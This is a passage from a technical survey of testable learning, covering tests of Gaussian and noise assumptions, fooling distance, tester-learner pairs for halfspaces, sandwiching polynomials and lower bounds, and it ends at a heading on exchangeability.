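Yes-or-no features allow only finitely many possible inputs, but a Gaussian has infinitely many, so the birthday argument rules out every tester. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove this by constructing, for any given tester, a distribution that defeats it. If the tester uses N examples, they draw M points from the Gaussian, with M much larger than N², and define P as the uniform distribution over those points.

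The total variation distance between P and the Gaussian is 1, the maximum, because P puts all its probability on M points, to which the Gaussian gives probability zero. However, N draws from P contain a repeat with probability at most N²/M. If there is no repeat, the draws are N different points that each came independently from the Gaussian, so they look exactly like Gaussian data. Averaged over the choice of the M points, the tester accepts P almost as often as it accepts the Gaussian. For example, a tester that uses a million examples fails when M is 10^14, because the sample has at most a 1% chance of containing a repeat. Using more examples does not help, because M can always be larger.

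Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so the set of possible inputs is finite, but it is still too large for a test to be practical. With 100 features of 32 bits each, there are 2^3200 possible inputs, and a test would need around 2^1600 samples. Finite precision also makes a Gaussian assumption literally false before anyone collects data, because any distribution over stored numbers has total variation distance 1 from the Gaussian. Yet nobody expects rounding in the last decimal place to ruin a learner, so total variation counts differences that have no effect on the task.

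Testing remains hard under a distance that takes geometry into account. The *earth-mover distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so rounding hardly affects it. But according to Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, testing Gaussianity in this distance still takes time exponential in the dimension, even when the data lie in a bounded box.

Another option is to assume that P has a simple form, such as a density that is a low-degree polynomial. This excludes distributions on scattered points and makes total variation testable again. But the user then has to justify the assumed form, and the examples above show how much could go unnoticed if it is wrong.

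### Fooling distance

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, keep P unrestricted and limit the differences that count. They choose a class F of yes-or-no tests, each of which is a function f that gives 1 or 0 for any input. The *fooling distance* between P and Q is

dist_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |.

Here E_P[f] is the probability that f outputs 1 on an input drawn from P, and the supremum is in effect the largest gap that any test in F produces. The fooling distance is at most the total variation distance, and the two are equal if F contains every possible test.

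The motivating example concerns patients with a certain disease, each described by n yes-or-no medical features. Suppose these features are uniformly distributed in the general population. If they are also uniform among the patients, they don't help predict the disease. They are useful if some simple rule picks out a group that is overrepresented among the patients. For instance, smokers with high blood pressure might make up 25% of the population but 40% of the patients. The class F consists of small *decision trees*, rules that ask a short series of questions about the features. A doctor who wants a usable rule loses little by ignoring differences that only an enormous tree could express.

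The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a single variable follows a given distribution, is a much older special case of this idea. It uses only tests of the form "is x at most t?" This restriction lets statisticians check for a bell curve with a few hundred observations, even though a total variation test is impossible. The hospitals' specification for chest scans uses only one test, "is the rule wrong about this patient?"

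The number of samples needed now depends on how varied the tests are. A common measure of this variety is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number d such that tests in the class can split some set of d points into yes and no in all 2^d ways. Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3, because lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. In n dimensions, halfspaces have VC dimension n + 1.

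A class of tests with VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε² samples. With that many, it is very likely that every test's frequency of 1s in the sample is within ε/2 of its true probability, for all tests at once. The tester compares each frequency with the test's probability of outputting 1 under P_ref and rejects if any differs by more than ε/2. When the frequencies are this accurate, the tester accepts if P = P_ref, and it rejects if any test's probabilities under P and P_ref differ by more than ε, because sampling error can reduce that difference by at most ε/2.

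The table compares the two costs at ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

| Yes-or-no features | Samples to test uniformity in total variation | Samples to test it against halfspaces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 2,100 |
| 30 | 3.3 million | 3,100 |
| 50 | 3.4 billion | 5,100 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10,100 |

The halfspace column would be the same for a Gaussian reference distribution, where testing in total variation is impossible.

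Even very rich classes of tests need a manageable number of samples by this count. At most about 2^8,000,000 programs fit into one megabyte, so the tests they can run have a VC dimension of at most about 8 million. Roughly 800 million samples would be enough to compare P with the reference on all of them. By the same count, total variation needs many more samples because it includes tests too complicated for anyone to write down.

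A practical specification must allow for small, harmless differences, and fooling distance makes this easier too. Canonne notes that such *tolerant testing* typically requires far more samples under total variation. The tester for a VC class estimates the fooling distance, so it can accept any distribution at a distance below ε/2 and reject any at a distance above ε with only a constant factor more data.

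These figures count samples, not computing time. A tester cannot run through every one-megabyte program, and even for halfspaces the search for the largest gap may be slow. Bun and colleagues make the connection precise. Mix equal numbers of draws from P, labeled 1, and from P_ref, labeled 0. The lowest error with which any rule in F can tell them apart is

½ · (1 − dist_F(P, P_ref)),

provided that reversing the answers of a test in F gives another test in F. A fooling distance of 0.1 thus means that the best halfspace is wrong 45% of the time. Finding that halfspace is an agnostic learning problem, the very task that seems to have no efficient method for arbitrary inputs. Testers that compare moments, such as means and correlations, with those of the Gaussian avoid the search.

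### How many samples a class of tests requires

The VC bound holds for every reference distribution, so it can be too pessimistic for a particular one. Bun and colleagues therefore also give bounds in terms of Rademacher complexity, which also appears in the Lean theorem. It depends on both F and P_ref. Draw m points x₁, …, x_m from P_ref and attach a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each. Write f± for the test f with its answers recoded as +1 and −1. The Rademacher complexity is

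R_m(F, P_ref) = E[ sup over f in F of | (1/m) · Σ σᵢ f±(xᵢ) | ].

The Rademacher complexity of a class of tests equals 1 if every pattern of signs on the m points drawn is matched by some test in the class. Matching random signs gets harder as m grows. For a class of VC dimension d, the complexity is at most a constant times √(d/m).

If m is large enough that R_m(F, P_ref) ≤ ε/16, then m samples plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more are enough to test with failure probability δ. The tester first measures the complexity of F on its sample. If it is too high, P cannot be P_ref, and the tester rejects. Otherwise, the sample frequencies are reliable for every test in F, and the tester compares them with the probabilities under P_ref.

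If R_m(F, P_ref) > 4ε and m is at least a constant times 1/ε², then every tester needs at least on the order of √m samples. The proof is another birthday argument. Suppose we draw m points from P_ref and split them at random into two groups. Because F can match random signs fairly well, some test in F gives noticeably different results on the two groups, so at least one group is more than ε from P_ref in fooling distance. But draws from that group look like draws from P_ref until a point repeats, which takes about √m draws.

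The upper bound is roughly the square of the lower bound. For halfspaces in 100 dimensions at ε = 0.1, the Rademacher complexity falls to the required level at roughly m = 10,000, so the number of samples needed is between 100 and 10,000, up to constants. Bun and colleagues show that Rademacher complexity alone cannot give a better formula, because some classes lie near each end of the range. When the tests are unions of k intervals on a line, about √k/ε² samples are enough, although learning such a union takes on the order of k. Total variation on k points is also near the lower end, since its class of tests has VC dimension k but testing needs only about √k/ε² samples. Other classes require almost as many samples as the upper bound allows.

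### What an accepted distribution can still get wrong

An assumption becomes practical to test once the user weakens it from "P is the reference distribution" to "P differs from the reference by at most ε on these tests." The weaker assumption gives no protection against differences that the tests don't detect. Two different distributions can even have a fooling distance of zero. Suppose the tests for the patient data look at no more than two features at a time, and that among patients a third feature is present exactly when one, but not both, of the first two is. Any two of these features look like independent coin flips, as they do in the general population, so every test gives the same result for both groups. Yet half of the eight possible combinations never occur among the patients, and a decision tree with three questions would find this pattern.

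Whether a tester should accept a non-Gaussian distribution depends on the intended use. The distribution that defeats Gaussian testers is uniform over 10^14 points drawn from a 100-dimensional Gaussian. Its total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1, the maximum, but its fooling distance against halfspaces is only about one in a million, so any flat boundary divides the points in almost the same proportions as it divides the Gaussian. A tester is right to accept it if only those proportions matter.

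A learner of convex sets can fail badly on the same kind of distribution. In high dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian lie at corners of the cloud they form, so none of these points is inside the region spanned by the others. For any selection of them, some convex set therefore contains the selected points and excludes the rest. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan label the points at random. Some convex set matches every label, but the labels a learner has seen provide no information about the others. They prove that, in sufficiently high dimension n, if a learner and tester use up to 2^(0.01n) examples between them, the tester accepts such a distribution and the learner's rule is barely better than guessing. That many examples would be enough to learn convex sets if the inputs were truly Gaussian.

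The specification should therefore state the class of tests, and the user has to argue that this class covers whatever the guarantee depends on. This takes some care even for halfspaces, because an agnostic guarantee depends on the inputs where a rule disagrees with the labels, and those inputs need not all lie on one side of a flat boundary. For this reason, Bun and colleagues test against these sets of disagreements instead of the halfspaces themselves when they transfer a learner's guarantee from P_ref to P. Their method requires labels for inputs that the learner chooses, and the teacher cannot provide those labels.

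## Testing only what the learner needs

A halfspace learner relies on Gaussian inputs only because Gaussian inputs let low-degree polynomials approximate every halfspace well. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan designed a test for conditions that ensure such an approximation. If the data pass the test, the agnostic guarantee holds even if the inputs are not Gaussian. If the data fail, the user gets no classifier.

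### The definition of a tester-learner pair

Fix a class of rules and a reference distribution, such as halfspaces and the standard Gaussian. Let A be a learner that returns a rule with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever the inputs follow the reference distribution. Let T be a tester that receives labeled examples and answers yes or no. A and T form a *tester-learner pair* if they meet two conditions:

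- *Soundness*, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan call composability. Take any distribution of labeled examples on which T answers yes with probability at least 1/4. On examples from that distribution, A returns a rule with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- *Completeness*. If the inputs follow the reference distribution, T answers yes with probability at least 3/4, whatever the labels are.

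Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a tester can be sound by always answering no, or complete by always answering yes. The running time of a pair is the combined running time of T and A.

Soundness covers every distribution, while T must accept the reference distribution but may reject others. If the teacher's grades are not Gaussian, the test may reject them and leave the teacher without a rule, but the teacher is still protected against a bad one. So the teacher doesn't have to argue that the grades are Gaussian, only that the examples are i.i.d.

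The numbers 1/4 and 3/4 are chosen for convenience. The guarantee does not cover a distribution that T accepts one time in five, so a single acceptance is weak evidence that the guarantee applies. Running T on 25 fresh samples and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of accepting such a distribution to below 1% and raises the chance of accepting the reference distribution to above 99%.

Later papers usually merge the two algorithms into one. In the version that Bun and colleagues use, the algorithm either rejects the data or returns a rule, and the probability that it returns a rule with error above opt + ε is at most δ. As with the hospitals' audit, δ does not bound the probability that a rule is bad given that the data passed. If the algorithm rejects data from some distribution 99% of the time, every rule it returns on that distribution could be bad even with δ = 0.01.

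### The algorithm for halfspaces

The test compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features. The degree of a moment is the number of factors in the product, so the average of x₁²x₂² has degree 4. For the standard Gaussian, a moment is 0 if any feature appears an odd number of times. Otherwise each feature that appears a times contributes a factor 1·3·5···(a − 1). The average of x₁² is therefore 1, that of x₁⁴ is 3, and that of x₁²x₂² is 1. (A change of coordinates reduces a Gaussian with any other known mean and covariance to this case.)

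In d dimensions, with k as the highest degree tested, the pair works as follows:

1. *Truncate.* Choose a cutoff t, which grows roughly with √(log d). Estimate how often each feature is larger than t in absolute value, and reject if any estimate reaches ε/(10d). Otherwise, discard the few examples with a feature beyond t.
2. *Estimate.* Compute every moment of degree at most k on the remaining examples.
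3. *Compare.* Reject if any of them differs from the Gaussian value by more than 1/(2dᵏ). Otherwise, accept.
4. *Fit.* On fresh examples, truncated in the same way, run polynomial regression with a somewhat lower degree.

Without truncation, a few very large values could dominate the estimates, and the true moments could be infinite. For an input beyond t, the learner predicts an arbitrary fixed label. This adds little error because the tester has checked that such inputs are rare.

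The tester ignores the labels. *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2024) defines this kind of tester by two numbers, the highest degree of moment it checks and the slack it allows in each comparison. Some slack is necessary because even a sample drawn from a Gaussian never matches the Gaussian's moments exactly.

### Why matching moments is enough

A halfspace classifies an input x by comparing a weighted sum v·x, called a projection, with a threshold. Polynomials approximate halfspaces badly near the threshold and far from the origin. The learner therefore needs the projection in every direction v to be very large only rarely, and to fall only rarely into any given narrow interval, since the threshold could lie there.

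A finite list of moments is enough to cover all of the infinitely many directions. Expanding (v·x)⁴ gives a sum of products of four features, each with a coefficient that depends on v. If the degree-4 moments are close to the Gaussian values, the average of (v·x)⁴ is close to 3 for every unit vector v. By Markov's inequality, the probability that |v·x| ≥ 5 is then at most about 3/625, or 0.5%, and higher moments give tighter bounds. The slack allowed in each moment has to be tiny because (v·x)ʲ can have dʲ terms, whose errors add up.

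Moments bound the probability of a narrow interval less directly. For the interval from y to y + ε, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan use a trapezoidal function that equals 1 on the interval and slopes down to 0 on both sides. Its average is at least the probability of the interval. They approximate this function by a polynomial, whose average is a weighted sum of moments and is therefore nearly the same for the data as for a Gaussian. The approximation breaks down far from the origin, but the bound on large projections limits the resulting error. Since the trapezoid's average is of order ε for a Gaussian, they conclude that the probability of the interval is of order ε for the data too.

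The test has to check moments up to a high degree, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose x is a fair coin flip with values −1 and +1. Its first three moments are 0, 1 and 0, the same as the standard Gaussian's, so a test that stops at degree 3 accepts it. Its fourth moment is 1, while the Gaussian's is 3. Over 10,000 Gaussian draws, the sample fourth moment has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a test that allows a deviation of 0.5 from 3 would almost always accept Gaussian data and would always reject the coin.

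Other distributions on a few values match more moments. For example, let x be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments match the Gaussian's, but its sixth is 9 instead of 15. For any m, some distribution on m values matches the Gaussian's first 2m − 1 moments. The table gives four of these distributions, each with a threshold rule whose probability differs clearly from its probability under the Gaussian.

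| Number of values | Moments matched | Event | Probability | Under the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | x ≥ 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 5 | x ≥ 0 | 83% | 50% |
| 39 | 77 | x ≥ 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 157 | 313 | x ≥ 0 | 55% | 50% |

Halving the discrepancy from 10 points to 5 takes about four times as many moments, so ensuring an accuracy of ε for halfspaces requires moments up to a degree of at least order 1/ε².

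The test can reject data on which the learner would have succeeded. Coin flips, for example, take only the values −1 and +1, and a straight line fits any labels on two points perfectly, so polynomial regression would do well on them even though the test rejects them.

### Sandwiching polynomials

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's pair runs in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari reduced this to d^Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best ordinary learners for the same problem up to those factors. In theory, then, testing the assumption adds little to the running time for this task.

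The improvement comes from replacing the trapezoid argument with one based on characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a distribution is the average of exp(isx) as a function of the frequency s, and its Taylor coefficients at zero are, up to simple factors, the distribution's moments. If two distributions agree on k moments and have tails like a Gaussian's, their characteristic functions nearly agree up to frequencies of about √k. This determines the probability of a halfspace to within about 1/√k, again up to logarithmic factors. An accuracy of ε therefore requires k of order 1/ε², consistent with the table.

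Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari also explain which other classes of rules allow this kind of test. Let f be a rule with values +1 and −1. Two polynomials p₁ and p₂ are *sandwiching polynomials* for f if

p₁(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p₂(x) for every x,

and both are within ε of f on average under the reference distribution.

Ordinary polynomial regression needs only one polynomial p for which the average of |f − p| is small. A small average under the Gaussian doesn't guarantee a small average on other data, because |f − p| is not a polynomial and its average can change a lot even if all the tested moments agree. The difference p₂ − p₁ is a polynomial, so the test limits how much its average can change. Its average is at most 2ε under the Gaussian, and on any data that pass the test it can be larger by at most the slack times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Since f lies between the two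 polynomials at every point, |p₂ − f| is at most p₂ − p₁. So p₂ is close to f on the actual data, and regression will find a polynomial that does about as well.

Every distribution that passes the moment-matching test gives f nearly its Gaussian average (a small fooling distance) if and only if f has suitable sandwiching polynomials with small coefficients. This follows from linear programming duality. One linear program searches the distributions whose moments nearly match the Gaussian's for the one that gives f the highest average. Its dual searches the polynomials that lie above f everywhere for the one that minimizes the Gaussian average plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The two programs have the same optimal value.

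This equivalence gives tester-learner pairs for many other settings, including rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, and *strongly log-concave* reference distributions, whose densities have a single peak and fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. For yes-or-no features coded as +1 and −1, the test checks that every product of up to k different features averages to about 0, as it does for independent coin flips. In the earlier example of patients who have a third feature exactly when they have one but not both of two others, the product of the three features is always −1, so a degree-3 test rejects. Bun and colleagues list a running time of n^O(log(s/ε)) for decision trees of size s on n such features.

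### Classes of rules that are much harder to test

For some classes, every tester-learner pair is far slower than an ordinary learner. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove this for convex sets under Gaussian inputs and for monotone rules under uniform yes-or-no features. A rule is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the prediction from yes to no. The table gives running times in dimension n.

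| Class | Reference distribution | Ordinary learner | Any tester-learner pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²) is enough |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) | at least 2^Ω(n) |
| Monotone rules | Uniform | 2^Õ(√n/ε²) | at least 2^Ω(n) |

The argument against learners of convex sets, which uses randomly labeled points, also applies to monotone rules. Suppose we draw 10²⁴ random records, each with 400 possible features. The chance that the second of two records has every feature of the first is (3/4)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁰. There are 10⁴⁸ ordered pairs, so the chance that any pair is related in this way is about 1%. If none is, a monotone rule can give the records any labels, because monotonicity only constrains the labels of related records.

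Suppose we label the records with coin flips and draw the data at random from this collection. The chance of a repeat among 100 billion draws is below 1%, so the tester has to accept. The learner's rule is then wrong on about half of the records not yet drawn. Since some monotone rule makes no mistakes, the tester-learner pair violates soundness.

An ordinary learner can be much faster because it is allowed to fail on this collection, which is not uniform. Low-degree polynomials approximate monotone rules and convex sets on average under their reference distributions, so Rubinfeld and Vasilyan found it surprising that moment tests cannot work for these classes. The classes lack low-degree sandwiching polynomials with small coefficients, since otherwise the moment test would give a fast tester-learner pair and contradict the lower bound.

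Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari show that the number of examples a pair needs depends on Rademacher complexity. Their upper and lower bounds have the same form as those for testing fooling distance. In effect, the sample must be large enough that every rule in the class has nearly the same error on it as on new data. Ordinary learners for a known distribution can succeed with fewer examples.

The monotone result also shows how heavily the ordinary learners depend on the uniform assumption. Suppose we require only that every group of n^0.99 features be uniform, up to a minute error. A tester can check this weaker assumption in time 2^Õ(n^0.99), which is less than 2^Ω(n). If a learner were equally fast under the weaker assumption, it would form, together with this tester, a tester-learner pair that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan have proved impossible. So learning monotone rules takes time 2^Ω(n) even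 when every group of n^0.99 features is almost exactly uniform.

### Testing assumptions about the labels

Agnostic learning allows any labels, which makes it slow. The exponent 1/ε² arises because the algorithm must handle the worst possible noise. Learning is much faster under milder noise, but the user must then assume something about the labels as well as the inputs. Theorists distinguish three main noise models. In the first two, a true halfspace assigns the labels and noise then flips some of them.

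- *Random classification noise*: each label flips independently with the same probability η.
- *Massart noise*: each label flips independently with a probability η(x) that may depend on the input, but never exceeds a limit η₀. An adversary may choose the function η(x).
- *Adversarial noise*: the labels can be anything, as in agnostic learning.

If a clerk mistypes 3% of exam results at random, the labels have random classification noise. If the results of borderline students are wrong more often, but never more than 40% of the time, the noise is Massart with η₀ = 0.4. If the clerk records one section's results backwards, the noise is adversarial, because the labels in that section are usually wrong.

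In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2026) presented the first efficient test of such noise models. They changed only the completeness condition, which now requires the algorithm to accept when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace with Massart noise. Soundness is unchanged, so an accepted rule has error at most opt + ε even if the noise isn't Massart.

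The algorithm takes a candidate halfspace h from any learner designed for Massart noise, then tries to certify that no other halfspace is much better. Suppose another halfspace f disagrees with h on 10% of inputs and makes the same mistakes on the other 90%. If h is the true halfspace and noise flips at most 30% of the labels where they disagree, h's mistakes there make up at most 3% of all inputs, and f's make up at least 7%. For f to have lower error, h would have to be wrong on more than half of the inputs where they disagree. The certificate has to rule this out for every other halfspace at once.

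Checking the rivals one by one takes time exponential in the dimension. Goel and colleagues instead cut the space into thin strips parallel to the boundary of h and compare moments inside each strip. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) had compared moments inside a band, but the strips give much sharper bounds. Under Gaussian inputs, two halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin at an angle a to each other disagree on a fraction a/π of inputs. The strip test certifies that the data nearly have this property for all rivals, within 1% of a/π plus ε.

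A further test has to limit the share of h's mistakes in each of these regions. The mistakes don't look like a Gaussian sample, because the adversary influences which labels flip. But Massart noise is equivalent to marking each example at random with probability η₀, then flipping the labels of some of the marked examples. The marked inputs look Gaussian, and the flipped ones are a subset of them. Goel and colleagues therefore use a test that still accepts after points are removed. It checks only that squares of low-degree polynomials are not much larger on average than under the Gaussian, and removing points can't increase a sum of squares.

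When η₀ is below 1/2 by a fixed margin, the procedure runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Goel and colleagues suggest running it before the slower agnostic pair. If it accepts, the user gets an equally good guarantee in much less time, and if it rejects, the slower pair may still work.

The margin below 1/2 is essential. If noise flips every label with probability 1/2, the labels are coin flips, and ordinary learning is trivial because every rule is wrong half the time and therefore optimal. But a tester-learner pair must accept such data, and accepting it certifies that no halfspace does noticeably better than guessing. Goel and colleagues show that this is as hard as agnostic learning appears to be, because no fast algorithm can distinguish coin flips from the known hard instances, in which some halfspace has a slight edge.

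These results concern halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, which split Gaussian inputs into equal halves. If 95% of students pass, the best rule is probably nothing like that. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, allow any boundary. Let γ be the share of Gaussian inputs on the smaller side, and let β = 1 − 2η₀ measure how far the noise is from coin flipping. Their algorithm certifies an error of at most opt + ε, and the number of examples it uses is

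d^( Õ(1/β²) · polylog(min(1/ε, 1/γ)) ) · poly(1/ε),

where polylog means a power of the logarithm. The running time is polynomial in this number.

Their algorithm also works with strips, checking that each contains about the right share of the inputs, that the moments inside each are nearly Gaussian, and that the labels agree with h often enough. The last check uses h(x)·y, the product of prediction and label, which is 1 when h is right and −1 when it is wrong. It verifies that the average of h(x)·y·p(x)² is at least about β times the average of p(x)² for every low-degree polynomial p. The squares p² serve as proxies for the regions where a rival classifier disagrees with h.

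Ordinary sandwiching polynomials are too inaccurate when γ is small. If the smaller side contains 0.1% of the inputs (γ = 0.001), an error of one percentage point in its probability is ten times the probability itself. Reducing the error to the size of γ takes a degree of order 1/γ², or a million. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct polynomials whose error is a fixed fraction of the smaller side's probability. Ignoring constants, their degree at γ = 0.001 is about 4,700.

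The noise rate also matters a great deal because 1/β² appears in the exponent. This term is about 6 at η₀ = 0.3 and 100 at η₀ = 0.45, so the algorithm becomes impractical well before the labels are pure noise.

### What the lower bounds depend on

Some of the lower bounds are unconditional theorems about the number of examples needed. Others apply only to statistical-query algorithms, which work from estimated averages, or depend on a conjecture.

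| Task | Lower bound | Also applies to ordinary learners? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex sets, monotone rules | 2^Ω(n) examples | No | Counts examples; no conjecture |
| Halfspaces, any labels | d^Ω(1/ε²) | Yes | Statistical queries; a similar bound assumes hard lattice problems |
| Halfspaces, coin-flip labels | d^Ω(1/ε²) | No | Statistical queries; a similar bound assumes hardness of learning with errors |
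| General halfspaces, Massart noise | d^Ω(log min(1/ε, 1/γ)) | Yes | Statistical queries |
| Nearly balanced halfspaces, Massart noise | d^Ω̃(1/β²) | No | Statistical queries |

*Learning with errors* is the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when each equation is slightly wrong, and much of lattice-based cryptography relies on it being hard. A fast algorithm for it would remove the cryptographic evidence in the third row but not the statistical-query bound. None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation in October 2026 does not affect them.

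### Data that are never exactly Gaussian

Real features are rarely Gaussian, and completeness doesn't guarantee that the tester will accept data that are only close to Gaussian. Suppose each feature is uniform between −√3 and √3. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, but the fourth moment is 1.8 instead of 3, so the moment test rejects. It does so even though such inputs have no long tails or clusters, and good learners for halfspaces exist for them. A user could replace the Gaussian with another reference distribution, but the tester of Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari needs that distribution's moments in advance, so knowing only that the data have some bell-shaped distribution isn't enough.

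Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces*, constructed a pair that accepts a whole family of distributions. The main requirement is a *Poincaré inequality*:

Var(g(x)) ≤ C · E[ |∇g(x)|² ] for every differentiable function g,

with a fixed constant C. In words, a function can vary much over the data only if it changes quickly at points where there are data. Two clusters with a gap between them violate this, because a function can be 0 on one cluster, 1 on the other, and change only in the gap. Independent features that are uniform between −√3 and √3 satisfy it with C of about 1.2. The family includes all strongly log-concave distributions with mean 0 and uncorrelated features of variance 1. If a well-known conjecture of Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits about convex bodies is true, it includes all log-concave ones with the same scaling. There are also mild conditions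 on tails and on narrow regions.

The test replaces equality of moments with an upper limit. The learner needs to know that, among inputs near its boundary, enough of them lie well away from the center in every direction along the boundary. Let Z be the square of the projection in such a direction. The Paley–Zygmund inequality states that

Pr( Z > E[Z]/2 ) ≥ ¼ · E[Z]² / E[Z²].

With E[Z] = 1, a fourth moment E[Z²] of 3 gives a probability of at least 8%, and a fourth moment of 1.8 gives at least 14%. The tester only needs the fourth moment to be below a fixed limit, so it can accept both Gaussian and uniform data. It has to verify the limit in all directions at once, which a semidefinite program does in polynomial time. The program searches for a proof that the limit minus the fourth moment is a sum of squares, and such a proof exists with high probability for data from a Poincaré distribution.

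Accepting more distributions weakens the guarantee. For arbitrary labels, *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* certifies an error of O(opt) + ε, meaning a constant times opt, plus ε. If the constant were 5 and the best halfspace were wrong about 8% of students, the certified limit would be 40% plus ε, which is hardly better than guessing. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when some halfspace is very accurate. The paper also gives an algorithm that achieves opt + ε and accepts every log-concave distribution with the same scaling, without the conjecture. Instead of that assumption about the inputs, the algorithm needs one about the labels, which is that the noise is Massart, and it does not test this.

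The table compares the options for halfspaces.

| Data the algorithm must accept | What the user still assumes about labels | Certified error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs, any labels | Nothing | opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Gaussian inputs, Massart noise, boundary through the origin | Nothing | opt + ε | Polynomial, for a fixed margin below 1/2 |
| Gaussian inputs, Massart noise, any boundary | Nothing | opt + ε | Between polynomial and exponential |
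| Poincaré inputs, any labels, boundary through the origin | Nothing | O(opt) + ε | Polynomial |
| Log-concave inputs, boundary through the origin | Massart noise | opt + ε | Polynomial, for a fixed margin below 1/2 |

Tolerant testers also answer the same objection, because they accept any distribution close enough to the reference. Theorists developed them partly to compare training inputs with deployment inputs, the task studied in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023).

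### Checking whether a class of rules fits

A user may want to know whether any halfspace fits the data before training one. Algorithms that test this also make distributional assumptions. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) lets them answer "abstain" as well as "accept" or "reject." With high probability, the algorithm must not reject if the labels follow a rule in the class exactly, and it must not accept if every rule in the class is wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs. It may abstain only if the distributional assumption is false.

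The number of labeled examples needed for this safety again varies by class. For conjunctions (rules that predict yes if every condition on a list holds), on the order of log n examples are enough, where n is the number of features. This is the same as when the user trusts that the inputs are uniform. Without any assumption, the number grows roughly in proportion to n. For halfspaces under a Gaussian assumption, about √n examples are enough if the user trusts the assumption, but an algorithm that may abstain needs at least about n^(2/3). With 10,000 features, and ignoring constants, that is 100 examples versus about 460. According to *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), algorithms that assume nothing need almost as many examples as training a halfspace and seeing whether it works.

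Monotone rules are the hard case here too. When inputs are uniform, an algorithm can check monotonicity by requesting labels for about √n inputs it chooses. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm that may abstain needs at least about 2^(n^(1/4)) labels if it chooses all the inputs in advance. Detecting that the uniformity assumption has failed can therefore take exponentially more labels than checking monotonicity under that assumption.

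### Use on real data

No one seems to have published trials of these tester-learner pairs on real data. The literature is theoretical, and *Relatively Smart* (2026) describes it as concerned mainly with computational complexity.

The amount of computation and data needed explains much of this. At ε = 0.1, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's algorithm uses moments up to a degree of about 280,000. The later bound of order 1/ε² is far better but still impractical. For the teacher's five grades and ε = 0.05, it suggests a degree of about 400, if we ignore constants and logarithms, and five features have about 89 billion different moments up to that degree. The slack is also too small to be practical. Even for degree 4 and 100 features, the algorithm's formula gives a slack of 5 × 10⁻⁹, and estimating an average that precisely takes more than 10¹⁶ examples.

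The teacher could easily check all 125 moments of the five grades up to degree 4, with a slack suited to the sample size. This would reveal skewed grades, strong correlations and heavy tails. It would not support the agnostic guarantee at any useful ε, because a distribution on only three values passes the same check for a single feature but differs from the Gaussian by 33 percentage points on one threshold rule.

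The polynomial-time algorithms are more plausible candidates for a trial, particularly the noise test of Goel and colleagues. When that algorithm accepts, it certifies that its halfspace is nearly the best one for the dataset at hand. Unusually, this certificate holds even if the examples were not drawn independently. Independence is needed only to extend the result to new students, and no test of moments can check for independence, because reordering the examples does not change the moments.

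## Independence and exchangeability in a stream of data

To reveal dependence, a test has to use the order in which the examples arrived. If similar students tend to enroll together, neighboring records resemble each other more than distant ones do, and shuffling the file would remove the pattern. Such a test checks a slightly weaker property than independence, called exchangeability. Examples are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution stays the same however we reorder them. This is always true of i.i.d. examples, but it can also be true of examples that depend on each other.

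Suppose one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another lands heads 70% of the time. We pick one at random and flip it 1,000 times. Any two orderings of the same results are equally probable, so the flips are exchangeable. They aren't independent, because many early heads suggest that we picked the 70% coin and so make later heads more likely.

By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by choosing a distribution at random and then drawing all the examples independently from it. Vovk (2026) shows in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* that, on infinite sequences, a test that wrongly rejects i.i.d. data at most 5% of the time also wrongly rejects exchangeable data at most 5% of the time. No test can therefore reject one assumption without rejecting the other. A single sequence contains draws from only one distribution, so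 it cannot show whether that distribution was chosen at random.

For a fixed number of examples, data can be exchangeable but far from i.i.d. If we shuffle seven cards numbered 1 to 7 and deal them all, the resulting sequence is exchangeable and never repeats a number. Seven i.i.d. draws from the same numbers are all different with probability at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6%. Seeing seven different numbers is therefore strong evidence against i.i.d. draws but no evidence against exchangeability. As Vovk notes, randomly permuting any dataset makes it exchangeable, but the result may be very far from i.i.d.

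### A correlation that one run cannot reveal

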